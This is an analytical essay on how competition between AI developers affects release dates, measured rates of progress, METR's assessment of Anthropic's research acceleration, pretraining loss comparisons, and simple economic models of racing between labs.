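Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, amid online excitement described in Semafor's *Google releases highly anticipated Gemini 3*. The model topped several public rankings. On 1 December, Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo declaring a code red and calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT. The Information broke the story, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirmed it with its own sources. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, ten days after the memo (*Introducing GPT‑5.2*, 2025).

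Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, inferred that OpenAI had completed GPT-5.2 before the code red memo, because OpenAI executives said that selected business customers had been trying the model for "several weeks" by the time of its release. The Information also reported that Altman told staff on 1 December that a new reasoning model was nearly ready to launch and was "ahead" of Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own tests.

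It is less certain whether OpenAI had also completed GPT-5.2 before Gemini 3 came out. Three weeks before GPT-5.2's release was 20 November, two days after Google's launch, and four weeks before was 13 November, five days ahead of the launch. The model's training data ran to 31 August 2025, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 is here*, so OpenAI can't have finished training it before September. The capability date therefore falls between September and late November.

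(Reporters disagreed about the model's code name. Kahn identifies GPT-5.2 as "Garlic", while The Information had described Garlic as a separate and possibly more important model, and VentureBeat expected it in early 2026. This makes little difference to the dates, because OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, was already telling colleagues about Garlic's test results in the last week of November.)

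The evidence that GPT-5.2's release date moved comes mainly from Tom Warren, a reporter at The Verge. Windows Central's *OpenAI is racing to give ChatGPT a flashy upgrade* (2025) quotes him as writing that OpenAI had planned to launch the model later in December, but that "pressure from competitors has moved the release forward" to 9 December. OpenAI released it on 11 December. If the original date was between 12 and 31 December, the release came one to twenty days earlier than planned.

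OpenAI's executives denied that Gemini 3 had brought the release forward. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, said the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". Max Schwarzer, who led the post-training team, told reporters that "this specific week we talked about many months ago", according to VentureBeat. Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025) reported that executives said it would be incorrect to see the model as a response to Gemini 3.

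Neither account is easy to dismiss. Warren's sources were anonymous, but they knew the approximate launch date several days in advance, so they were probably close to the planning. They could still have been wrong about the reason. The executives spoke under their own names and knew the plan first-hand, but they had a motive to deny any hurry because OpenAI was facing several lawsuits and, as Axios noted, heavy criticism for rushing models to market.

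Both accounts could also be partly true. OpenAI could have discussed the release week in the summer without committing to it, and the plan may have slipped to late December before the code red pulled it back. Some employees reportedly asked for a later release so that they could improve the model (Bellan, 2025, *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*). If so, managers chose an earlier date than some of their staff wanted. It seems more likely than not that competition brought GPT-5.2 forward, but by three weeks at most.

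The gaps between OpenAI's launches suggest a far bigger acceleration, but they could have shrunk without any hurry. By 9to5Mac's dates, OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August and GPT-5.1 on 12 November, 97 days later. GPT-5.2 followed after only 29 days. Simo told Axios that OpenAI works on several versions of its models at a time. If one team starts a six-month project in May and another starts one in June, their models will come out a month apart without either team rushing.

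### The dates compared

| Responding model | Rival's launch | Capability date | Release date | How far the release moved | Support for the release claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bard** (Google) | ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Open-ended conversation: by May 2021. A chatbot fit for release: after November 2022, by Pichai's account | 21 March 2023 | Between almost nothing and some months | Moderate. The sequence is suggestive, but no earlier plan is known |
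| **First Claude** (Anthropic) | ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Spring 2022 | Limited access around January 2023, general access on 14 March | Unknown | Weak to moderate. Anthropic cites rivals' progress, but money may explain the timing |
| **o3-mini** (OpenAI) | R1, 20 January 2025 | By 17 January 2025 | 31 January 2025 | No visible change | Weak. Altman's motive is clear, but the model came out on schedule |
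| **GPT-5.2** (OpenAI) | Gemini 3, 18 November 2025 | Between September and late November 2025 | 11 December 2025 | Between nothing and 20 days | Moderate. A reported plan moved, though executives deny it |

These cases provide evidence about release dates but almost none about testing. Anthropic ended a period of restraint, and Google released a type of product it had considered too flawed for its reputation. There is no evidence that either company cut its tests in response to ChatGPT. A rival's launch can shorten the release lag by ending a wait during which little testing was happening, and in that case the shorter lag is not a sign of less careful testing.

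The effect also seems to have shrunk, along with the lag between finishing a model and releasing it, which limits how far a release can be brought forward. In 2022 Google and Anthropic both had models they had kept from the public for many months. By late 2025 OpenAI was releasing a new model within weeks or a few months of finishing it. But four models are too few to establish a trend.

Governments, like rivals, can move a release date. In 2026 OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and Altman told staff that the federal government had asked for the staggered release, according to The Information. He also said this was the best path to a wide release as soon as possible. The general release had to wait for officials even though OpenAI was competing hard with Anthropic at the time.

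### Would the products have come out anyway?

Sceptics can object that companies talk about competition when they are about to launch something anyway. Promising a quick answer to a rival reassures customers and investors, and the promise is easy to keep if the product is due in a fortnight. Declaring an emergency, or "code red", is also a management technique. Chen told Bloomberg, in *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), that OpenAI does it when it wants staff to focus on one topic. Fortune reported that Altman expected to do it once or twice a year "for a long time". If a company declares a code red every year, some launches will come soon after one by chance.

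The objection fits o3-mini very well. Altman had announced the launch timing before DeepSeek released R1, and OpenAI kept to it, so it would be a mistake to count the launch as a response to DeepSeek.

The sceptic's objection is less convincing for GPT-5.2. The model was certainly close to ready, but the release claim also implies this, because a company can only bring a launch forward by a few weeks if the model is nearly finished. To defeat the claim, a sceptic would have to show that GPT-5.2 would have come out on 11 December anyway. Schwarzer's statement supports that, but Warren's report contradicts it. OpenAI was also not using competition as an excuse, since its executives insisted that Gemini 3 had nothing to do with the date.

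The objection that the models were ready anyway is weaker for Bard and Claude. Google had LaMDA for well over a year and Anthropic had Claude for months without opening them to everyone, so readiness doesn't explain why that changed in the winter of 2022–23. ChatGPT is an obvious possible explanation for both companies, especially Google, which had plenty of money and had declared an emergency over ChatGPT. Anthropic's finances are a serious alternative explanation for Claude.

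### Did anyone build a model sooner?

None of these launches clearly led a competitor to build a capability earlier than planned. LaMDA, Claude and o3-mini all existed before the launches that supposedly provoked their release. GPT-5.2 was at least well advanced when Gemini 3 came out. It was released 23 days later, which would have been very little time to build a model from scratch. The investment that followed ChatGPT may have brought later models forward, but it came too late to affect these.

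Bard comes closest to being an exception. If Pichai is right that Google's chatbot was not good enough in November 2022, Google's engineers improved it over the following months, and the emergency may have made them do so faster. If it did, Google had a presentable chatbot sooner, which slightly advanced a capability date as well as a release date. But the underlying ability to converse was already at least eighteen months old.

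OpenAI's code red may even have delayed some capabilities. Bloomberg reported that Altman told staff to put off work on autonomous AI agents and advertising to concentrate on ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported that he had also directed teams to pause both the Sora video app and work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Keegan's *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*. It is hard to know what pausing AGI work meant in practice, since OpenAI describes most of its research as work towards AGI. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that the code red applied to ChatGPT as a product, not solely to the development of its underlying models.

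Competition with Google would have delayed the release of an agent that OpenAI postponed in December 2025, and would also have delayed its development if researchers stopped working on it. Kahn and colleagues report that OpenAI planned to end the code red after eight weeks, in late January, so the direct delay to such projects was probably no more than about two months. That is still longer than the twenty days by which OpenAI could have brought GPT-5.2 forward.

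## How do release dates distort measurements of AI progress?

Epoch AI dates GPT-4 to 14 March 2023 in its list of record-setting models. OpenAI released the model that day but had finished training it about seven months earlier. Companies rarely say when they finished a model, so people charting progress from public information mostly have to use release dates. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to plot, by release date, each model that beat all earlier releases. The evaluation group METR has also used this method.

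If developers always wait six months before releasing a model, every point on a chart of capabilities by release date is six months late, but the slope is correct. A change in the wait changes the slope, so if developers start releasing models sooner, the chart can show progress speeding up even though they are improving their models at the same pace as before.

### How a changing lag alters the trend

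Suppose a developer completes a model at time t and releases it after a lag L, at time t + L. A model completed one month later then comes out 1 + dL/dt months later, where dL/dt is the change in the lag per month of completion time. The gain in ability between the two models is the same whichever dates are on the chart, so

measured rate = true rate / (1 + dL/dt)

If a developer completes models at a steady pace over 24 months while the lag between completion and release falls evenly from 7 months to 1, it releases the first model in month 7 and the last in month 25. Two years of progress therefore appear in 18 months of releases. The lag, L, falls by a quarter of a month each month, so dL/dt is −0.25 and progress measured by release date looks 1/(1 − 0.25) = 1.33 times as fast as it is.

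If the lag rises from 1 month to 7 instead, the releases run from month 1 to month 31. Two years of progress then appear to take 30 months, so the measured rate is 24/30 = 0.8 times the true rate.

A falling lag can inflate the trend only temporarily, because the lag can't fall below zero. If it fell by a quarter of a month each month, a seven-month lag would disappear after 28 months. The measured rate would then drop back to the true rate, and progress would appear to slow even though the developer was working as fast as ever. The lag can't fall by more than its original length, so the effect is small over longer periods. A six-month fall makes two years of progress appear to take 18 months, which inflates the measured rate by a third, but over ten years of progress the same fall inflates the rate by only about 5 per cent.

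A growing lag has no such mathematical limit, since a company could hold each model longer than the last. In practice, the company needs revenue, and its rivals would keep setting public records. Once the lag stops growing, the measured rate of progress is accurate again, but the chart still trails actual capabilities by the full length of the longer lag.

Releasing more often can also make progress look faster. If a chart holds the best score flat until the next release, the public record falls further behind the developer's work when releases are rare than when they are frequent. Epoch AI tested for this by drawing straight lines between successive records, and its main conclusions held. But the lines still connect release dates, so they don't correct for changes in the lag between development and release.

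### Do shorter lags explain the speed-up on public charts?

According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capabilities index has grown almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two years before, with a 90 per cent acceleration in April 2024. For a falling release lag to explain all of this acceleration, 24 months of releases would have to cover nearly 46 months of work, so the lag would have had to fall by almost 22 months. The long lags described earlier were much shorter, at seven months for GPT-4 and ten for o1.

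Shorter release lags could still account for part of the apparent acceleration. If the lag fell by six months during those two years, releases in that period would have contained 30 months of work, and progress would have looked 1.25 times as fast as it was. The true acceleration would then be about 1.5 times instead of 1.9.

The timing of the lags also matters. GPT-4's seven-month lag comes near the start of the record. If OpenAI held the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo for one month before release, it completed the two models about 19 months apart but released them only 13 months apart. Release dates would then make progress before the acceleration look about 46 per cent too fast, and so understate how much progress sped up afterwards.

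A falling lag should steepen the trend on every benchmark, because the same models appear on all of them with the same release dates. Epoch AI found acceleration on three of four measures but none on WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. This is weak evidence against the lag as the main cause, though the group had only about a year of WeirdML data from before the other measures accelerated. Epoch AI's best-fitting explanation was the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. Their scores jumped once and then rose two to three times as fast as those of other models.

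A single launch date can largely determine the rate of progress measured over a few months. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an article about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, estimates from a graph that Anthropic's index rose by about 8 points between Claude Opus 4.6 in early February 2026 and the Mythos announcement in early April. That is about 48 points a year, but it would have been about 24 if Anthropic had announced the same model two months later. Anthropic estimated that progress sped up by a factor of 1.86 if the faster trend began with Opus 4.5, and 4.28 if it began with Opus 4.6.

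### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Researchers with access to a company's internal data can include unreleased models in their measurements of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed attempt so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran inside the company from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time METR staff. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic let it use the company's models for free. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

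METR's main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. Both indexes use item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. According to *Epoch AI*, a reference page about the research group, Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code and added its own benchmarks. The AECI data cover about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public set, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few results link the internal and public data, so scores on the two indexes are not directly comparable.

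Bot Mutiny reports that METR found the AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

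Shorter release lags almost certainly did not produce this result. To look 1.9 times as fast for a year, Anthropic would have had to release about 23 months of work in 12 months, which means cutting its lag by nearly 11 months. It held the first Claude for nine to twelve months in 2022–23, but by 2025 lags across the industry were much shorter.

When METR included all developers' models, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny reports that METR gave two possible reasons for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would mean 1.9 exaggerates the change. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which could make the comparison with their scores misleading.

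Another explanation, from the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, is that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, but at different times. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The leading score across all companies was therefore already rising quickly before October 2025, which would make the later change look smaller when METR included every company. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's speed-up may have come largely from adopting large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

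This matters for METR's estimate of what caused the acceleration. METR guessed that most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, came from AI helping with the research, but called that judgement substantially uncertain. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI's help alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR also thought that other factors had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. Anthropic had similarly attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research.

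Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the confidential details might help rival developers move faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that the redactions included the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the full version. METR added that much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

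The finding also covers a limited kind of ability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on benchmarks with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the length of real tasks their AI systems could complete. At an 80 per cent success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The rate at which scores rise could still have doubled, since scores can accelerate while models remain poor at messy work. But the comparison is a good reason not to read the AECI as a measure of how useful a model is.

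### What the unreleased models added

Adding other companies' models lowered METR's estimate to 1.4, while adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares METR's 1.9 with an earlier figure of about 1.7, which Anthropic published with one of its Haiku models, and attributes the rise to the recent internal models.

The unreleased models did more to change the shape of the trend. Mowshowitz writes that with public models alone, someone could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate. The later internal models kept scoring above that line, so a jump alone no longer fits. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with different subsets of models and found that a jump at Mythos plus a slope 1.63 times as steep as before matched the data quite well.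 That would still be an acceleration, but by less than a factor of 1.9.

nostalgebraist finds Anthropic's late-2025 speedup in Epoch AI's public index, without using any internal models. Internal data add information about the most recent months. If a developer releases models three months after finishing them, the public chart is always missing the last three months of its work, and those months matter most for judging whether a new trend is continuing.

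Adding unreleased models to a chart can also distort the measured pace of progress if the dates are inconsistent. Suppose a chart places released models at their launch, two months after completion, but places the newest internal model at its completion. Twelve months of progress then fit into ten months on the chart and look 1.2 times as fast, as if the lag had fallen by two months. Over a year, a mismatch of five or six weeks would turn an estimate of 1.7 into 1.9. dprkay noticed that two of the unreleased models on METR's graph share dates with public models and inferred that they are different versions of the same pre-trained model. Their scores differ from those of the public versions by about 1.7 points, or three weeks of progress at the recent pace.

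### Pretraining loss

A developer can measure *pretraining loss* as soon as it has pre-trained a model, before fine-tuning, safety tests or a decision about the launch. During pre-training, a model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average, over text it has not seen before, of

−ln(probability given to the token that came next)

A lower loss is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Researchers often use *perplexity* instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. This model's perplexity would be 2, which matches the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

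*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's losses in November 2026, partly to support a proposal for shared limits on development. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer view of where the company stood. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined the figures for 13 models, all tested on a fixed sample from OpenAI's codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

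Although a model's loss does not depend on its release, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham plotted the released models by release date. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes OpenAI's chart as using "release or evaluation date", so its one internal model may be dated by evaluation rather than release. Cotra and colleagues left that model out when they fitted the trend. In any case, a changing release lag could not have produced an effect as large as theirs, because the models released over nine months would have had to reflect more than five years of work.

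Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied in December with Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called loss "an excellent research tool" but pointed out that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. The Japanese site oaoage, in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), collected Kaplan's examples:

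| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | about 0.904 | 127 |
| **o1** | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| **o3** | about 0.902 | 149 |
| **GPT-4.5** | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. That is well over a year of progress at Anthropic's earlier pace of about 15.5 points a year. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

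Loss is therefore good evidence about one stage of building a model but poor evidence about the finished product. The sevenfold change at OpenAI does not mean its models were gaining ability seven times as fast.

Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes can be compared between companies, not the losses themselves. Companies also divide text into tokens differently. According to *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. If two models are equally uncertain about a passage, each with a total loss of 90, the one that splits it into 100 tokens averages 0.90 per token and the one that splits it into 130 averages 0.69.

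Anthropic's chart also shows how much the public record can leave out. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), published by the Chinese outlet 机器之心, reports that the chart includes three unreleased models, dated August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss and scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released.

### Anthropic's measures of its own research

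Kaplan proposed tracking other things alongside loss, including how much AI speeds up AI research. Companies can measure this month by month, whether or not they release anything. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's software as in 2024. It warned that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because the figure is based on the number of lines of code and not their quality.

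Anthropic also informally polled 130 employees about Mythos Preview. On average, they estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. By the autumn, informal reports from staff using internal models had reached about twelve times, according to Cotra. People are not good at judging their own productivity gains. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no".

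Even an accurate productivity figure would not show how fast the models were improving, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra works backwards from METR's result. To double overall progress without more computing power, Anthropic would have to find algorithmic improvements perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power matter equally in that search, the speed of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would need to work four to nine times as fast. Because ideas also get harder to find, Cotra guesses that the figure is now about ten, which is close to what staff report.

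Anthropic had made a very different estimate in the spring: doubling overall progress would take roughly a fortyfold uplift, about ten times the fourfold uplift its staff reported. By that estimate, even a twelvefold gain would fall well short of doubling progress. The two calculations rest on different assumptions about how much research output depends on people and how much on computing power, and surveying staff cannot show which is right.

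Data on who does the research may be more informative than opinions about speed. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal figures that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027. On that trend, people were still leading most of the research in late 2026, even if AI did much of the work.

Small differences between these estimates matter because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a threshold if AI is plausibly the cause. In a public document in August 2026, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated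 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

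## How could racing bring the capabilities themselves forward?

Anthropic's models may have been improving about twice as fast since late 2025, but rivalry may not be the cause. Racing can bring a capability date forward only if it changes something developers need to build models. Rivalry could lead a company to spend more on chips and staff, or to move effort from safety to capability. The company could also release a model early and put the revenue into the next one, or use AI in its own research sooner. Each route depends on several steps, and some routes could save far more time than others.

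An ability's capability date is the date when the first developer reaches it. A company two years behind the leader can therefore double its budget without changing that date, unless it overtakes the leader or pressures the leader into working faster.

### How much time extra computing power saves

Suppose, for illustration, that the computing power used in training grows 4-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 6-fold. Effective compute then grows 24-fold a year. Suppose also that a capability appears once effective compute passes some threshold. A developer that suddenly doubles its computing power reaches the threshold earlier by the time that growth would have taken to double it:

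ln 2 / ln 24 = 0.22 years, or about 2.6 months

The saving is the same whether the threshold is one year away or ten.

Now suppose that rivalry raises the growth rate instead. In a less competitive world, computing power grows 3-fold a year and efficiency still grows 6-fold, so effective compute grows 18-fold. A threshold 5.5 years away in that world lies at about 8 million times today's effective compute. If rivalry lifts the growth of computing power from 3-fold to 4-fold, the wait becomes

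5.5 × ln 18 / ln 24 = 5.0 years

The lasting change in growth cuts 9 per cent off any wait, so it saves more time the further away the threshold is. The table compares it with a one-time doubling in the same less competitive world. (The doubling saves 2.9 months there instead of 2.6, because effective compute is growing more slowly.)

| Wait without racing | Saved by a one-time doubling | Saved by lasting 4-fold growth instead of 3-fold |
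|---|---|---|
| **1 year** | 2.9 months | 1.1 months |
| **5.5 years** | 2.9 months | 6 months |
| **15 years** | 2.9 months | 16 months |

A lasting change is also much harder to achieve. After five years of 4-fold annual growth, the developer needs 4.2 times as much computing power as it would have had without racing, and after ten years about 18 times as much. A company that spends twice what it otherwise would have each year, with no faster growth in spending, gets only the one-time saving.

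The same goes for a temporary burst of spending. If rivalry lifts growth to 4-fold a year for two years and growth then returns to 3-fold, the developer has 1.8 times the computing power it would have had, which saves about 2.4 months. It may lose some of that gain if it paid for the burst with money it would have spent later. Whether racing brings a distant capability forward by months or by years therefore depends mainly on how long the developer can keep growth above its old rate.

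The example treats efficiency as independent of computing power. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, so extra chips may also raise efficiency, and the true savings could be larger.

### More money for chips and staff

Extra spending brings a capability forward only if it buys chips that would not otherwise have gone to leading developers, and if the developers use those chips for research that finds something new. In the short run, the first condition is less likely to be met, because chip factories, power stations and data centres take years to build. If three companies bid against each other for a fixed supply of chips, they pay more but get no more chips in total.

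A bidding war could still move the capability date by changing who gets the chips. The date would come sooner if the leader bought chips that would have gone to a laggard, and later if the chips ended up spread more evenly. With effective compute growing 24-fold a year, dividing one company's chips equally among three would put each about four months (ln 3 / ln 24 years) behind where the one company would have been.

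High prices encourage manufacturers to build more factories and generating capacity, so supply can increase over five or ten years. Racing is therefore more likely to speed up growth over a decade than to produce a large jump next year.

Experienced researchers are also scarce, and a company that hires them from a rival doesn't increase the total number. It can, however, get more work from the staff it already has. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) mentions that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin pushed its AI team to work 60-hour weeks and described this as necessary to win the race. Longer hours help less if researchers spend many of them waiting for chips to run their experiments.

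Rivals may also duplicate each other's work. If three companies each spend a month finding the same improvement, they have done three months of work for one month of progress. Racing makes this more likely because a company that wants to keep its lead has a reason not to publish. For example, if rivalry raises the growth of computing power from 3-fold to 4-fold a year but secrecy lowers the growth of efficiency from 6-fold to 4.5-fold, effective compute still grows 18-fold a year and capabilities arrive no sooner.

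### Moving effort from safety to capability

How much time a company can save by cutting safety research depends on how much of its resources that research was using. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, a lab working at full speed puts 50 per cent of its computing power into capability research, 5 per cent into safety and 45 per cent into serving customers. It gets through the period in 18 months, a figure Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project.

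In the model, computing power doubles every six months, and the pace of research rises with the square root of the computing power that goes into it. If a lab puts a share x into capability research, the number of months it needs, T, follows from

e^(γT) = 1 + √(0.5/x) × (e^(18γ) − 1), where γ = (ln 2)/12

Halving the research share from 50 to 25 per cent lengthens the period only from 18 to 22.1 months, partly because of the square root and partly because a slower lab reaches each later stage with more chips.

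By the same formula, a lab can gain only so much by hurrying. If it moved all the computing power it uses for safety research into capability research, it would finish in 17.5 months, only half a month sooner. If it kept its safety research and instead moved all the computing power that serves customers, it would finish in 14.6 months. The second gain is larger because customers use nine times as much computing power as safety research.

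Safety work also takes researchers' time and can delay them, which the formula leaves out. A lab that uses hardly any computing power for safety may still save weeks by dropping a required test.

Cutting back on safety does not necessarily speed up research either. Gan (2026) points out in a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, that a lab can run extra safety research on computing power taken from customers, which leaves its capability dates unchanged. Likewise, a lab that cuts safety research to serve more customers becomes less careful without building anything sooner. Some safety research also improves capability, so cutting it could slow a lab down. Abraham and colleagues also raise the possibility that hurried development causes minor accidents and a public backlash that stalls progress.

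### Revenue from an earlier release

An early release can help a company build its next model sooner, but only if the launch brings in money the company would not otherwise have had and the company spends it on research. In that case, cutting the tests on one model can bring forward the capabilities of a later one, so the release claim and the capability claim are no longer independent.

Extra sales from an early launch are unlikely to save much time on their own. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company launches a model two months early, earns an extra $2 billion and adds it all to a computing budget of $40 billion. That buys 5 per cent more computing power, which saves five or six days if effective compute is growing 24-fold a year. If the early sales persuade investors to put in $20 billion, the saving rises to about a month and a half. Most of the saving therefore comes from investors,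 who might have been willing to pay after a private demonstration anyway. Competition can also reduce revenue by forcing companies to lower their prices.

Serving customers uses chips too. According to Gan, Anthropic has described its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it divides among research, model development, customers and internal use, and has said that demand has historically exceeded capacity. If a launch takes a fifth of a company's chips away from research, the revenue has to pay for a quarter more chips in total just to restore research to its former level. So far, research has kept more than a small share. Gan also reports that one frontier lab spent at least 73 per cent of its 2026 computing budget on things other than paying customers.

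User data could also help, because customers' conversations show where a model fails and supply examples for training. This data probably helps most with tasks that customers already bring to the model, and less with abilities that few of them use, such as running AI experiments.

### Earlier use of AI inside the company

A company can use a model to help build the next one without releasing it. Companies would want to do this even without rivals, so racing brings capabilities forward only if it makes them do it sooner or on a larger scale, for example by using a model before the usual checks are complete or giving AI agents more chips. Removing a wait before internal use may save only a few weeks, as in the forecasting exercise described earlier.

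Using AI more heavily in research could save more time. In Gan's model, AI makes research ten times as fast by the end of the period as at the start, with the same computing power. A lab working at full speed therefore takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability scale and only three to cover the second. If rivalry led a lab to use AI more intensively and its research became 25 per cent more productive throughout, the formula gives a period of 15.6 months instead of 18.

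Limited computing power could prevent AI agents from speeding up AI research, because agents that write code and propose experiments run on the same pool of chips as the experiments. Secrecy is less of an obstacle here than it is for research that companies would otherwise share, since the leader can benefit from its own model without releasing it.

METR guessed that AI's help with research explains most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, but that estimate doesn't measure how much of the help was due to racing, because Anthropic might have used its models just as heavily without competitors.

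### Why more rivals can mean more speed

In a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues present a model in which a more fragmented industry shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed. Speed raises a firm's chance of winning, while safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the model assumes that firms see enormous value in being first and that AGI could be catastrophic.

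A toy version, with formulas that are not the paper's own, shows why fragmentation has this effect. Let n firms share the pool equally, so that each has resources m. A firm puts x into speed and m − x into safety. Its chance of being first is its share of the industry's total speed, and the chance that its AGI is safe is proportional to what it spent on safety. If a firm gains only by being first with a safe AGI, and its rivals' combined speed is Y, it chooses x to maximise

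x / (x + Y) × (m − x)

When all the firms behave alike, each puts (n − 1)/(2n − 1) of its resources into speed. That comes to a third with two firms, two fifths with three and three sevenths with four. Since the pool stays the same size, total speed rises in the same proportion. (A single firm would put nothing into speed, because nothing in the toy version gives it a reason to hurry. A real monopolist would want revenue.)

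The share spent on speed rises with the number of firms because a firm's chance of winning depends on its speed relative to the total. With two firms, each contributes half of the total, so a firm that speeds up also raises the total it is measured against. In a large field, the total barely changes, and the firm's chance of winning rises almost in proportion to its speed. If the expected wait for AGI is inversely proportional to total speed, a wait of six years with two firms becomes five with three. The winner's AGI is also less safe, because the winner's safety budget falls from a third of the pool to a fifth.

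This result depends on adding up the speeds of separate firms. Three small firms together then advance as fast as one firm with all their resources, provided they put the same share into speed. If the firms duplicate each other's discoveries, or if a capability requires a single very large training run, dividing the resources among them could delay AGI even though each firm puts a larger share into speed.

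### The critical market size

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size. A firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI below that size, but firms still race above it, even though achieving AGI then has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda, one of the three economists, told UChicago News that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

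Suppose, using invented numbers, that AGI has a 60 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 2, and that otherwise the winner gains 1 and the other firms gain nothing. A firm that wins the race then gets 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.8 on average. If a rival wins with equally dangerous AGI, the firm gets −0.6 × 2 = −1.2 on average. The firm would therefore rather win than lose, although it would be best off if nobody built AGI, because its payoff would then be 0.

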